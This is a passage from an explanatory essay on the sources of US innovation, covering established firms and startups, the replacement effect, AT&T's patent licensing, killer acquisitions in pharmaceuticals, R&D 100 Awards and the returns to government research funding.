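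Most of these firms, such as builders, dentists and restaurant chains, were never startups, and the census does not record what their founders intended. The 28% from the venture capital model comes closest to an estimate for ambitious startups alone, but it is also the least certain number in the debate.

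## Why established firms develop some inventions and neglect others

Established firms account for at least half of US productivity growth, but they pass over some valuable inventions. When every established firm passes over an invention, it reaches the economy only after a startup has grown large, which took even Ford and Google nine years. How fast a new technology spreads therefore depends partly on whether it suits the firms that already have the customers.

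### What established firms do well

A large firm can spread the cost of research over large sales. Suppose a maker of washing machines can spend $10 million on research and find a way to save $2 on each machine. If it makes 20 million machines a year, it saves $40 million in the first year. A startup that makes 100,000 a year would save $200,000, so it would need 50 years to earn the money back. The startup could try to license the method to the large firm, but it would have to reveal enough to show that the method works, and the large firm might then use it without paying.

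Large sales make small improvements to an existing product more worthwhile, which may be one reason why Garcia-Macia and colleagues attribute so much growth to firms improving their own products. Large sales don't help with a product that nobody sells yet, but an established firm may still have cash, factories, data, customers and experience with regulators.

All of these except data mattered for BioNTech and Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) describes how researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did much of the basic science, and startups, including BioNTech, worked out how to deliver the vaccine safely. Pfizer then handled testing, production and distribution. Regulators authorised the vaccine in December 2020, about nine months after the two companies began working on it together. BioNTech had never brought a product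 to market and could hardly have built an organisation like Pfizer's in that time.

Large firms can also put many kinds of specialists to work on one problem. To build Google Translate, Google's computer scientists worked with database engineers and with hardware engineers who modified the company's own chips. In *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, a Fuqua School of Business interview, Ashish Arora says it is hard to imagine a startup doing this. His claim now seems too strong, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models translate well. However, both companies rely heavily on chips that established firms designed.

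### The replacement effect

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product than a newcomer does, because the new product takes sales from the monopolist's old one. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a company sells the only drug for a disease and expects it to earn $1 billion in profit over its remaining life. A better drug would earn the company $1.5 billion but cost $700 million to develop. Replacing the old drug would add only $500 million in profit, so the company would lose $200 million by developing the better one. A startup has no profits from an old drug to lose. If it developed the better drug and competed with the old one, it might earn $1.1 billion, or $400 million after development costs, and leave the established company with $200 million.

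| What happens to the better drug | Established company's profit | Startup's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops it | $1.0 billion | nothing |
| The established company develops it | $0.8 billion | nothing |
| The startup develops it | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |

The company does best by not developing the drug, unless it expects a startup to do so. In that case it should try to develop the drug first, because $0.8 billion is better than $0.2 billion. An established firm can therefore ignore an invention for years and then invest heavily in it as soon as a serious rival appears, so its past neglect is a poor guide to how fast it will move later.

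### When knowledge and customers mislead

In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark offered an explanation that does not depend on profits from existing products. They distinguished between knowing how a product's components work and knowing how the components fit together. Their example is a company that makes large ceiling fans when somebody invents the portable fan. Both products have blades, a motor and a switch, but the designer of a portable fan has to balance size, weight and airflow in a new way. The ceiling fan company probably has separate teams for blades and motors, which are used to discussing only the questions that matter for ceiling fans. As a result, the company can design a bad portable fan even if its engineers are excellent.

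Kasper Instruments made this kind of mistake. It sold machines that line up a patterned mask with a silicon wafer so that a chip maker can print circuits on it. In older machines the mask touched the wafer, and in newer ones a tiny gap separated them. The parts were almost the same, but accuracy now depended on how the gap-setting mechanism worked with the rest of the machine. Kasper began offering a machine with a gap in 1973. When customers complained that it was inaccurate, Kasper blamed how they used it. Its engineers also dismissed Canon's much better machine as a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

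The replacement effect does not explain Kasper's failure well, because the company was already selling the new kind of machine. But the effect may have influenced other firms in the industry. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) cites later research by Henderson as evidence that makers of these machines were reluctant to compete with their own products.

Christensen (1997) argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* that good firms can also fail by listening to their best customers. He studied hard disk drives because the industry changed so quickly. Each new generation of drives was physically smaller than the last. The first small drives held less data, so existing customers did not want them, and few other buyers did.

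Seagate, the leading maker of 5.25-inch disk drives for desktop computers, had working 3.5-inch prototypes by 1985. It shelved the project because its main customers wanted more storage and had no use for a smaller drive. Conner Peripherals, a startup, sold 3.5-inch drives to Compaq for portable computers, and Seagate followed only in 1988. Large firms also have less reason to enter small markets. Winning a new market worth $50 million a year would double the sales of a startup that already sells $50 million, but would add only 1% to those of a firm with $5 billion. By the time the market is large enough to interest the big firm, the startup may have several years' more experience.

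### A test with disk drives

The replacement effect and Christensen's argument can both explain why Seagate was slow. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) used data from the same industry to measure how much the replacement effect contributed. According to the 2013 version of the paper, only about half of established drive makers ever moved to a new size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

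He built a model of the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, in which each firm decides every year whether to make the new drives, carry on as before or leave the industry. He then reran the simulation, removing one influence each time. To remove the replacement effect, for example, he split each established firm into a part that made old drives and an independent part that was free to make new ones. The table gives the results from the 2013 version. The gap is the percentage of newcomers that had adopted the new drives minus the percentage of established firms that had, averaged over several years.

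| Simulation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All influences included | 10.3 |
| Established firms ignore lost sales of old drives | 5.3 |
| Firms ignore the advantage of moving before rivals | 16.5 |
| Established firms and newcomers pay the same to switch | 51.7 |

Without the replacement effect, the gap is about half as large. In the published version, this effect accounts for at least 57% of the gap. Igami also estimates that switching cost established firms less than half of what it cost newcomers, which is evidence against the idea that established firms were simply too slow or bureaucratic to make the new product.

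Firms that waited too long often gave up. In the model, an established firm's chance of switching to the new drives in a given year peaked at 37% in about 1988 and then fell to 1%. About a dozen firms were already making the drives by then, and another firm could not expect to earn back its costs.

Igami inferred the costs from what firms did, not from their accounts. He also assumed that firms' expectations about the market were right on average, so he could not test whether managers underestimated small drives, as Christensen believed. The replacement effect was probably the main reason for the delay in this industry, but the model does not rule out others.

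### Bell Labs and the patents it had to share

Large American companies in the 1870s and 1880s mostly bought inventions from outsiders. Thomas Edison opened his "invention factory" at Menlo Park in 1876, General Electric started a research laboratory in 1900, and AT&T, Kodak and DuPont followed. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2021) found that companies in the 1920s and 1930s invested in science because their inventions increasingly relied on it and American universities could not meet their needs. Large firms in industries with few competitors were especially likely to invest in science.

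AT&T fitted that description better than almost any other company. It ran most of the US telephone network and bought its equipment from its own manufacturing company, Western Electric. In 1925 it founded Bell Labs, which by 1950 employed about 1% of all American scientists and engineers. Researchers there invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. Developing the transistor took physicists, chemists and metallurgists, and the metallurgists had learned to purify semiconductors while making radar parts during the Second World War.

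A government investigation in 1934 found that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents but was actively using inventions covered by only 4,225 of them. The company had little reason to develop products outside telecommunications, and because it had a monopoly, it had little reason to develop new telecommunications products quickly.

In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made more than 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied against a breakup. In a January 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of other industries and to license its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone. The licensing requirement applied to 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force.

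*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measures how other inventors used AT&T's patents. It compares 4,533 of them with about 70,000 other patents from the same year and field that had been cited equally often before the antitrust lawsuit against AT&T. Citations to the two groups stayed similar until 1954, when AT&T proposed to settle the lawsuit by accepting a duty to license all its patents. Over the next five years or so, other companies cited the AT&T patents 17% more than they otherwise would have.

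The increase was 32% among startups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies. AT&T had previously charged a fairly modest 1% to 6% of the sales price, so small firms may have found it harder to negotiate a licence than to pay for one.

Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. AT&T's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones, so a startup that could now use AT&T's inventions couldn't reach its customers. The version published in 2020 reports the same difference between industries and describes the increase outside telecommunications as lasting.

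Citations count the patents that build on an invention, so they are a poor measure of how many useful products followed. Many followed from the transistor. AT&T began licensing its transistor patents in 1952, while the lawsuit was still pending, and held symposia to teach other companies' engineers. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2022) found in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that the technology then spread much faster. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore later credited the start of Silicon Valley's growth to AT&T's liberal licensing and to researchers who left Bell Labs to work elsewhere.

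Forcing firms to share their patents might not work as well today. AT&T built on its own patents somewhat less after the settlement, but Watzinger and colleagues think regulation limited the drop by allowing the company a set rate of return. A firm without that protection might cut its research much more.

### Why large firms do less science

Most large companies no longer do research on the scale of the old laboratories. In the 1960s, DuPont's scientists published more articles in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT's and Caltech's combined. According to Arora and Belenzon, DuPont published 749 scientific articles in 1994 and 245 in 2015, although its yearly patents more than doubled between 1994 and 2012.

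Other companies changed in a similar way. Basic and applied research fell from about 30% of US business spending on research and development in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. The rest went on development, which turns existing knowledge into products. Total spending grew, so the amount spent on research did not necessarily fall. But Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, found that company scientists in a range of industries published less between 1980 and 2006, and doubt that changes in publication habits were the main reason.

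One likely cause is that competitors benefited more from published research. By 2015, rivals' patents cited a company's research about twice as often as the company's own patents did. Universities had also grown, so companies could get more of their science from outside. In the Duke interview, Arora adds that the end of the Cold War reduced government purchases that had supported industrial research in some sectors.

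In *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues distinguish companies that did research at the technological frontier from those that did it mainly to understand and use other people's discoveries. Companies had less need for the second kind of research once universities and startups began turning academic discoveries into products. A few leading companies continued to do basic science, including Google, whose researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

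Leaving science to universities and startups works better in some fields than in others. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) argues that small firms cannot fully replace corporate laboratories, which combined many disciplines on a large scale. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) found that patents now draw less on novel science, and that this decline is correlated with large firms' withdrawal from science, especially physical science. The correlation does not show that the withdrawal caused the decline, since firms may have withdrawn from fields where science had become harder to use.

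The retreat can also hurt startups. Arora points out that a company without its own scientists is less able to judge an early technology, so a startup with a new material, for example, may have to develop it much further before anyone will buy the startup.

### When a large firm buys a startup

Selling to an established firm can be the fastest way for a startup to reach customers. In 2005, Google bought Android, a small startup developing phone software. Google had no phone software of its own to protect, and it could afford to give Android to phone makers for free because it expected to earn money from searches and advertising. The first Android phone went on sale in 2008, and the system had more than a billion users by 2014.

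Buying a startup that threatens an existing product can have the opposite effect. Suppose the startup in the drug example already holds the patent on the better drug. It expects to earn $400 million, so it will accept any price above that. The established company will earn $1 billion if nobody develops the drug and $200 million if the startup does, so it will pay up to $800 million to stop it. If the company buys the startup for $600 million and shelves the drug, both sets of owners are better off, but patients never get the drug. The company could instead develop the drug after buying the startup, but it would earn $200 million less than by shelving it.

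Something similar may have happened with Acthar, a drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. Its maker, Questcor, had a monopoly in the United States. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, accused Questcor of buying the drug to protect its monopoly.

Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects over about 25 years to find out how common such cases are. They counted a project as a potential competitor if it treated the same kind of condition and worked in the same way as one of the buyer's drugs. After an acquisition, these projects were 23.4% less likely to continue in development than projects that did not overlap with the buyer's drugs. They detected no difference before the acquisition.

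The drop came mainly where the buyer's drug had few competitors and many years left on its patent. We would expect this from the drug example, because a company that is about to lose its profits anyway has little to protect. Buyers also made unusually many of these deals just below the price at which they would have had to notify the competition authorities.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested more innocent explanations. The pattern was the same when a startup had only one drug, which suggests that buyers weren't just dropping a startup's weaker drugs to concentrate on its best one. It also seems unlikely that buyers wanted the staff more than the drugs, because only 22% of the startups' inventors ended up working for the buyer, and they became no more productive there.

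Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions were meant to end a competing project, or about 46 to 63 a year. Without those acquisitions, the industry would continue about 4% more of its drug projects. That is a loss, but the overall effect on patients could still be positive, because the chance of selling to a large company encourages people to start new drug projects. These estimates may not apply to software, where it is harder to tell whether a buyer has ended a project or built it into one of its own products.

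### Hiring the inventor

An established firm can also hire an inventor who might otherwise work for a startup. Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023) argue in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* that it may do this even if it has no use for the invention. In their model, the firm pays the inventor more than a startup could and then leaves the idea undeveloped, for the same reason that the company in the drug example would buy its rival.

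NBER's *Patterns of Inventor Employment and Creative Output* (2023) linked patents to US employment records for about 760,000 inventors. The share who worked at firms more than 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees rose from 48.9% in 2000 to 57.3% in 2016, while the share at firms no more than five years old fell from 14% to 7.5%. About 64 of every 10,000 inventors started companies in 2000, and that rate fell by 44% over the next 15 years or so.

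Akcigit and Goldschlag matched inventors who joined large firms with inventors of similar age and past output who joined young firms. After the move, those at large firms earned 12.6% more but applied for about 6% fewer patents, and other patents cited their work about 12% less.

Akcigit and Goldschlag say that these estimates are not causal. Inventors who want secure jobs may both choose large firms and patent less, or large firms may assign inventors to work that does not lead to patents. Applications also fell in both groups, perhaps because firms tend to hire people after unusually productive years. The estimated drop was about 21% among inventors who joined young firms and 27% among those who joined large ones, so the difference between the groups is small compared with the drop in each. The results fit the model in which firms hire inventors to stop them from competing, but they are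 weak evidence for it, because nobody observed the ideas that firms left undeveloped.

The effect on the economy also seems modest. In a rough calculation, Akcigit and Goldschlag associate inventors' move from young to large firms with 0.6% more patent applications and 5.3% fewer citations. But the calculation does not count the companies that inventors no longer start. Companies founded by inventors began with an average of 8.1 employees, compared with 5.7 at other companies. Those that survived grew by nearly 70% by the age of five, compared with 41% for the others.

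## What public laboratories and public research money contribute

Startups and established firms both depend on research that governments paid for. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) gives the broadest estimate, attributing at least a fifth of the growth in American businesses' total factor productivity since the Second World War to government research outside defence. That fifth overlaps with the shares of growth that startups and established firms account for, since they can build their improvements on public research. The spending took about a decade to raise productivity, and some expensive public programmes seem to have raised it very little.

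### Running laboratories, paying for research and buying products

The US government runs laboratories, pays other organisations to do research, and buys new products before ordinary customers want them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, works on projects ranging from reactor materials to large 3D printers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, mostly pays scientists at universities and hospitals. In the early 1960s, the Air Force and the space agency NASA bought most of the integrated circuits that American companies made. The chips were still too expensive for almost anyone else, and the orders let manufacturers learn to make them cheaply.

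Companies, universities and non-profit organisations manage almost all national laboratories under contract, so official statistics often count them as outside the government. Fieldhouse and Mertens report that businesses, universities and research centres managed this way do most of the research that the US government funds, while the agencies' own staff do much less.

In the US, governments have also spent more than the private sector on basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular product in mind, and less on development. Over the postwar period, governments spent an average of 0.23% of GDP a year on basic research and 0.61% on development, while the private sector spent 0.14% on basic research and 0.97% on development. Industry and government spent about the same on American research and development in 1980, but by 2010 industry paid for 60% of it and the government for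 30%, according to Fleming, Greene and colleagues in *Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation* (2019).

### Who develops award-winning products

*Where Do Innovations Come From?* (Block and Keller, 2008) uses a prize, the R&D 100 Awards, because sales are a poor guide to what public laboratories invent. Each year since 1963, *R&D Magazine* has given the awards to 100 new products that it considers technically important. Winners include the cash machine (1973), the fax machine (1975) and a nicotine patch (1992). Organisations nominate their own products, outside juries from business, government and universities assess them, and the editors choose the winners.

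Block and Keller picked three years at random from each decade between the 1970s and the 2000s and classified all 1,200 winners from those years by the kind of organisation that developed them. They called an American winner private if only companies had worked on it, and public or mixed if a federal laboratory, a university or another public or non-profit body took part. The public or mixed group also included companies less than ten years old that were founded by university or laboratory scientists and had received federal research money.

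Private winners accounted for 83 of the 97 American products (86%) in 1971 and 27 of 88 (31%) in 2006. The decline was steepest among the largest companies. The table shows awards involving the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest American companies. It also shows awards to companies that had ever received money from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme under which federal agencies reserve a small part of their research budgets for small firms.

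| Year | Fortune 500 company alone | Fortune 500 company alone or with partners | Companies with SBIR money, past or present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 38 | 41 | 0 |
| 1979 | 29 | 35 | 0 |
| 1988 | 14 | 22 | 8 |
| 1997 | 7 | 15 | 21 |
| 2006 | 2 | 6 | 22 |

Federal laboratories took the place of the largest companies, averaging about 35 awards a year in the last two decades of the study. Most went to the Department of Energy's laboratories, which originally developed nuclear weapons. Lawrence Livermore in California won seven in 2006, including one for data-mining software and others for instruments that detect explosives or nuclear material. It developed four of the seven with small or medium-sized companies.

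This fits the retreat of large companies from science that Arora and colleagues found in company scientists' publications. But the size of the shift depends on how one classifies joint projects. In 2006 Oak Ridge won an award for a metal surface treatment it had developed with 14 partners, including large and small companies, and Block and Keller's rules count it as a federal laboratory's product. Under these rules, a product would count as public or mixed even if a company did nine tenths of the work. Block and Keller also contradict themselves on projects that involve both a university and a laboratory, assigning them to the laboratory in the main text and to the university in a footnote. That could move awards between those two groups but not between private and public.

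In Nintil's *Where do innovations really come from?* (2016), the blogger José Luis Ricón counted the 2006 awards again and put joint projects in a separate group. He found 53 private winners, 27 public and 27 mixed. These add up to 107 rather than 100, so at least one figure is wrong. He also included foreign companies, which Block and Keller left out and which won about 12 awards that year. Without them, his private group would be about 41 of 88, or 47%. That is well above Block and Keller's 31% but far below the 86% of 1971. For 2015, he counted 61 private winners, 26 public and 11 mixed.

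Ricón also objects to treating companies with federal grants as partly public, since the companies chose the projects and did the work. The objection is reasonable in deciding who invents, but the grants clearly matter when asking who pays. How much they matter depends on whether the companies would have gone ahead without them.

### The misreading of 77 out of 88

Block and Keller also tried to count the winners that had federal funding. For 2006, they counted 77 out of 88. These were the 61 public or mixed winners, plus 16 of the 27 private ones, where they found evidence that federal money had supported the work.

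The economist Mariana Mazzucato turned this into a much stronger claim. In a passage that Nintil quotes, she wrote that 77 of the 88 most important innovations between 1971 and 2006 had been "fully dependent on federal research support". The figure covers only 2006, and it counts products that received some federal money. If a company spent $5 million developing a sensor and $300,000 of that came from a federal grant, the sensor would count among the 77, just as a product funded entirely by the government would. Mazzucato also wrote that the awards exclude information technology, but software was a category in 2006, and two of Livermore's seven winners that year were computer programs.

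The corresponding number for 1975 is 41, but it is less reliable. For that year, Block and Keller counted a company's product as federally funded if the company got at least 1% of its revenue from the federal government, even if the money went to a different division. General Electric accounted for nine such products. The two groups they describe for 1975, 14 public or mixed winners and 23 from companies with federal revenue, also add up to 37, not 41. Because the test for 2006 was stricter, the rise from 41 to 77 may understate the growth in federal support.

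### Who enters the contest

Public laboratories win at least as many R&D 100 Awards now as they did in the years Block and Keller studied. Federal laboratories took part in 47 of the 2021 winners and shared 18 of those awards with partners, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Federal labs take home 47 R&D100 awards and 10 special recognitions* (2021). National laboratories won 41% of the awards in 2025, according to the magazine, now called R&D World (2025). In 2026 they were the main entrant for 51 of the 100 winners and companies for 21, according to Buntz's *Presenting the 2026 R&D 100 Awards Winners* (2026). Oak Ridge alone won 18. These counts use slightly different definitions, but all three are above the 35 a year that Block and Keller found.

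The judges of the R&D 100 awards chose the 100 winners in 2026 from 149 finalists, so the results depend heavily on who enters. Public laboratories have good reasons to enter, because they need to show Congress and the public that their work is useful. In *R&D 100 award entry kick-off season begins*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory invited staff to a December 2008 event on how to enter, three months before the deadline. A large company with a marketing department may have little use for the prize.

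Block and Keller reply that every organisation benefits from the publicity, and that they see no reason for juries to prefer public laboratories. Their reply addresses bias among the judges but not changes in who enters. They give no figures for entries, so it is unclear how much of the Fortune 500's decline from 41 awards to six occurred because large companies invented less, and how much because they stopped applying.

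The awards also favour "cool gizmos" that engineers love, as Block and Keller admit. Scientific instruments do well, and public laboratories develop many of them for their own experiments. The awards miss much of what the Defense Department pays for, because secret weapons can't win. They also miss much of what established firms do to raise productivity, since better ways of running a factory rarely win.

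Every award also counts the same. In 2026 Oak Ridge won with a dishwasher, developed with Samsung, that uses up to 30% less energy, and Los Alamos won with a neutron detector. If Samsung sells the dishwasher to millions of households, it could matter far more to the economy than the detector. But it may never reach the shops, since R&D World requires only that a product be available for sale or licence. The awards are good evidence that public laboratories can take inventions close to the market, usually with a company's help, but very weak evidence about what share of the economy's innovation comes from those laboratories.

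### Patents that rely on public research

Patents cover far more inventions than the awards do. Fleming and colleagues examined every US patent granted to American inventors since 1926. They count a patent as relying on federal research if the government owns it, if it acknowledges federal support, or if it directly cites a patent or scientific paper that does. By that definition, the share of patents that rely on federal research reached 30.0% in 2011 and was 28.2% in 2017. The number of these patents doubled from 22,647 in 2008 to 45,220 in 2017 because patenting as a whole grew quickly.

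Startups rely on federal research more than other companies do. Of the 121,765 patents that venture-backed companies received between 1976 and 2016, 34.6% relied on federal research, compared with 21.7% of all corporate patents. Fleming and colleagues suggest that young companies cannot afford much research of their own, so they look for promising technology elsewhere. Google's patent on PageRank, the method it first used to rank web pages, for example, acknowledges government support.

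Patents that rely on federal research also seem to be more important. Among corporate patents granted in 2010, those that relied on it received an average of 6.33 citations from later patents within five years, compared with 4.42 for the rest. The difference remains when Fleming and colleagues compare patents of the same type.

However, a patent can cite research without relying on it much. Suppose a company patents a battery and cites 30 earlier works, one of which is a paper by a chemist with a federal grant. The paper may have given the company the idea, or a lawyer may have added it to describe the background. The patent counts either way. The method also ignores indirect links. If the battery patent instead cited only a private patent that grew out of federal research, it would not count.

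More importantly, tracing citations cannot show what would have happened without the government's money, and Fleming and colleagues say they do not estimate it. A company might have done the same research itself a few years later.

### Medical research and private patents

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, tried to answer that question for medicine. The government may give more money to fields that are about to produce discoveries anyway, which makes the effect of the money hard to isolate. To get around this, they used the way NIH awards grants. NIH consists of separate institutes, such as those for cancer and for heart disease. Committees score each application, and each institute funds its best-scoring applications until its budget runs out. One of two equally good applications can therefore be funded and the other rejected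 because one institute had more money, or fewer strong applicants, that year. As a result, some research areas receive extra funding for reasons that have little to do with their promise.

Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million of NIH money led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), which summarises another version of the study, gives a figure of 3.1. A few drug patents are worth billions of dollars but most patents are worth almost nothing, so these counts alone don't show whether the return is good.

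Very few of these benefits appear in the government's own patents. Only about 10% of NIH grants lead directly to a patent, according to earlier research that Fleming and colleagues cite. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs*, a study of drugs approved between 2010 and 2019, concludes that very little NIH money produces patents that protect an approved drug from competition. Scientists with NIH grants mostly publish what they learn, and a company can use a published discovery about how a disease works to develop a drug and patent the drug itself. The public research then contributes a great deal to the drug even though the government owns none of it, so a low patent count does not necessarily mean poor technology transfer.

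### From research budgets to productivity

This debate is about productivity, and patents are only a step towards it. Fieldhouse and Mertens measured the whole path from public research money to productivity for the US economy from 1948 to 2021. They collected every postwar decision by Congress on the research budgets of five large funders: the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, NASA, NIH and the National Science Foundation. They read the history of each major change to find those that Congress made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy at the time.

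They used budgets rather than spending because the money often goes out years after Congress approves it. By then companies know that it is coming and may already have reacted. For each period after a budget change, up to 15 years, they estimated an equation that in simplified form is:

productivity after h years = constant + γ(h) × budget change + controls

Here γ(h) is the effect h years later. The controls include past productivity, the existing stocks of public and private research, and stock market returns in industries such as technology and health. Stock returns help because investors may notice a promising technology long before it raises productivity. If Congress then funded research on that technology, γ(h) could otherwise include gains that would have happened without the funding.

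The table shows what typically followed an increase in research budgets outside defence. Fieldhouse and Mertens scale the increase so that it eventually raises the government's stock of research by 1%. That stock is the accumulated value of past research, minus what has become obsolete.

| Time after the budget increase | What changes |
|---|---|
| First year and a half | Research spending hardly moves |
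| 3 to 8 years | Up to 0.5% more people work in research |
| About 6 years | Research spending peaks |
| 7 to 13 years | An index of valuable new patents is up to 2% higher |
| About 10 years | The number of new science and engineering doctorates peaks, more than 1% higher |
| 8 to 15 years | Total factor productivity is clearly higher, by about 0.2% at the end |

It makes sense that researchers come first, then patents, then productivity. Much of the delay comes before the research is finished, because agencies take years to spend the money and students take years to earn a doctorate.

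Some of the 0.2% has other causes, such as the additional schools, universities and roads that state and local governments built after these increases. After removing the effect of this construction, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1% larger stock of government research raises business productivity by about 0.11%.

This small percentage implies a very high return because the stock of research is small, averaging about 6.6% of GDP over the period. Enlarging the stock by 1% therefore costs about 0.066% of GDP. If output then rises by 0.11%, each dollar returns about $1.67 a year, or 167%. Fieldhouse and Mertens' own estimates for non-defence research range from 140% to 210%, far above what they find for roads and other public infrastructure.

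We should be cautious about returns this high. The data cover 74 years, which contain fewer than five separate 15-year periods, so a few large changes in research budgets strongly influence the estimates. Fieldhouse and Mertens note that standard margins of error tend to be too narrow over such long horizons. Some of the largest changes are in NASA's budget, and excluding it leaves the estimated effect on productivity similar but much less certain. The estimates are also averages for the past, and additional funding may go to weaker projects.

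Still, other methods point in the same direction. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, a 2024 study by Dyèvre that follows individual companies concludes that the decline in government research can explain about a third of the slowdown in US productivity growth since the war. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, explains why such broad studies are worth having despite their uncertainty. Researchers can study a single programme much more carefully, but that programme may not be typical.

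For defence research, Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting gain in productivity, only a modest rise between the second and eighth year after a budget increase. They suggest that secrecy limits how far the results spread. Defence money also goes mainly to development. At the peak, about 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to developing products such as weapons, while up to 32 cents of each extra non-defence dollar went to basic research. But 15 years may be too short to see how military technology affects civilian industry. Fieldhouse and Mertens also cite a study of several rich countries by Moretti and colleagues, which found that defence research raised private research and productivity growth.

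### The war and the moon

The Second World War provides the strongest evidence that public research with a practical aim can have lasting effects. The US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development contracted companies and universities to work on radar, penicillin and other urgent problems. Gross and Sampat (2023) compared places and technologies that received many of these contracts with others that received few. The contracts helped create local clusters of inventors and high-technology companies, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The wartime funding had ended decades earlier, so something else must also have sustained the clusters.

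The moon programme seems to have had no comparable effect. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, studied American manufacturing from 1947 to 1992. They faced the same problem as Azoulay and colleagues. NASA deliberately hired companies that were already good at what it needed, so those companies might have grown quickly without it.

To avoid relying on NASA's own choices, they used Soviet research to define space technology. They took declassified CIA reports on Soviet space research after 1958 and looked for American patents on similar subjects from before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. These patents showed which industries in which counties already had relevant skills when the space race began.

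Kantor said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that employment, output and capital grew by 35% to 50% among recipients of NASA money, relative to other places and industries. But other industries in the same counties did not grow faster, nor did neighbouring counties. The contractors grew without becoming much more productive. Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by only about 30 cents, while general government spending typically raises it by 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works.

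Whalley said that the effects were not much larger in the late 1980s and early 1990s than in the 1960s and 1970s, so the benefits were not simply delayed. Kantor attributes this to the programme having combined and sped up existing technologies while producing little new knowledge.

This is hard to reconcile with Fieldhouse and Mertens, who find that increases in NASA's budget alone raised national productivity by about as much as other non-defence research did. They cite Kantor and Whalley as evidence of spillovers, although Kantor and Whalley emphasise how few they found. The findings may differ partly because Kantor and Whalley compare places with each other, so they would miss a benefit that reached the whole country equally. If NASA's orders made computer chips cheaper for every factory in America, factories near its contractors would gain no more than the rest, and the comparison would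 show no effect.

But the national estimate is also uncertain, because NASA's budget grew enormously in the early 1960s, when productivity was already growing quickly for other reasons, and fell shortly before productivity growth slowed. Fieldhouse and Mertens control for past trends, but with only one moon programme, no method can fully separate its effect from other causes. I put more trust in the local finding that contractors did not become more productive, and I treat the programme's national effect as unknown.

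### Does public money replace private research?

Government research could have little effect if it replaces research that companies would have done anyway. A company that wins a grant for a project it had already planned can spend its own money on something else or pay it out to shareholders. Government projects can also hire scarce scientists away from companies. If a national laboratory recruits 100 chemists from industry, the total amount of research hardly changes.

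There is some evidence of this for small firms. In 2000 the economist Scott Wallsten found that SBIR grants replaced companies' own research spending almost dollar for dollar. If so, the 22 award-winning companies with SBIR money in 2006 are weak evidence of what the programme achieved. But Myers and Lanahan (2022), whom Fieldhouse and Mertens cite, found that the Department of Energy's part of the programme produced large benefits for other companies' research. Both findings could be right, since a grant could produce knowledge that others use without increasing the recipient's own spending.

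For the economy as a whole, Fieldhouse and Mertens find that private research increased slightly after a rise in non-defence budgets. The stock of private research peaked at 20 cents higher for each extra dollar of federal non-defence research. However, the stock of defence research was up to 34 cents lower after 15 years, so part of the increase in non-defence research displaced other public research. After a rise in defence budgets, private research first increased by 85 cents per dollar, then fell about as far below where it would otherwise have been. Companies may have brought forward work they would have done anyway.

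Cuts to public research money also seem to do damage. Babina and colleagues (2023) found that when universities lost federal grants, researchers published less and fewer people started high-technology companies. This suggests that private investors did not make up for the lost money.

Public money can be wasted even when it does not replace private money. Block and Keller, who want the government to do more, complain that five agencies might support 30 teams that are working on the same problem and don't know about one another. Some duplication is useful, because nobody knows in advance which team will succeed. But the teams can't learn from each other's failures if they don't know the others exist. Block and Keller also report the suspicion that members of Congress direct research money to their own districts with little regard for the results.

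The laboratories have tried to get more of their work into use. Since 1980 Congress has passed several laws that require them to share technology with companies. Block and Keller report that in 2006 the Department of Energy's laboratories had 2,416 agreements to do work for other organisations and 3,474 that let outsiders use their equipment. These figures show plenty of contact with industry, but a company that rents a microscope for a week counts as much as one that builds a new product around a laboratory's discovery. Joint projects seem to have become less common among R&D 100 Award winners, falling significantly since a peak around 2009 (Buntz, 2024, *Oak Ridge National Lab leads R&D 100 Awards with 218 wins*).

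### Public laboratories and AI

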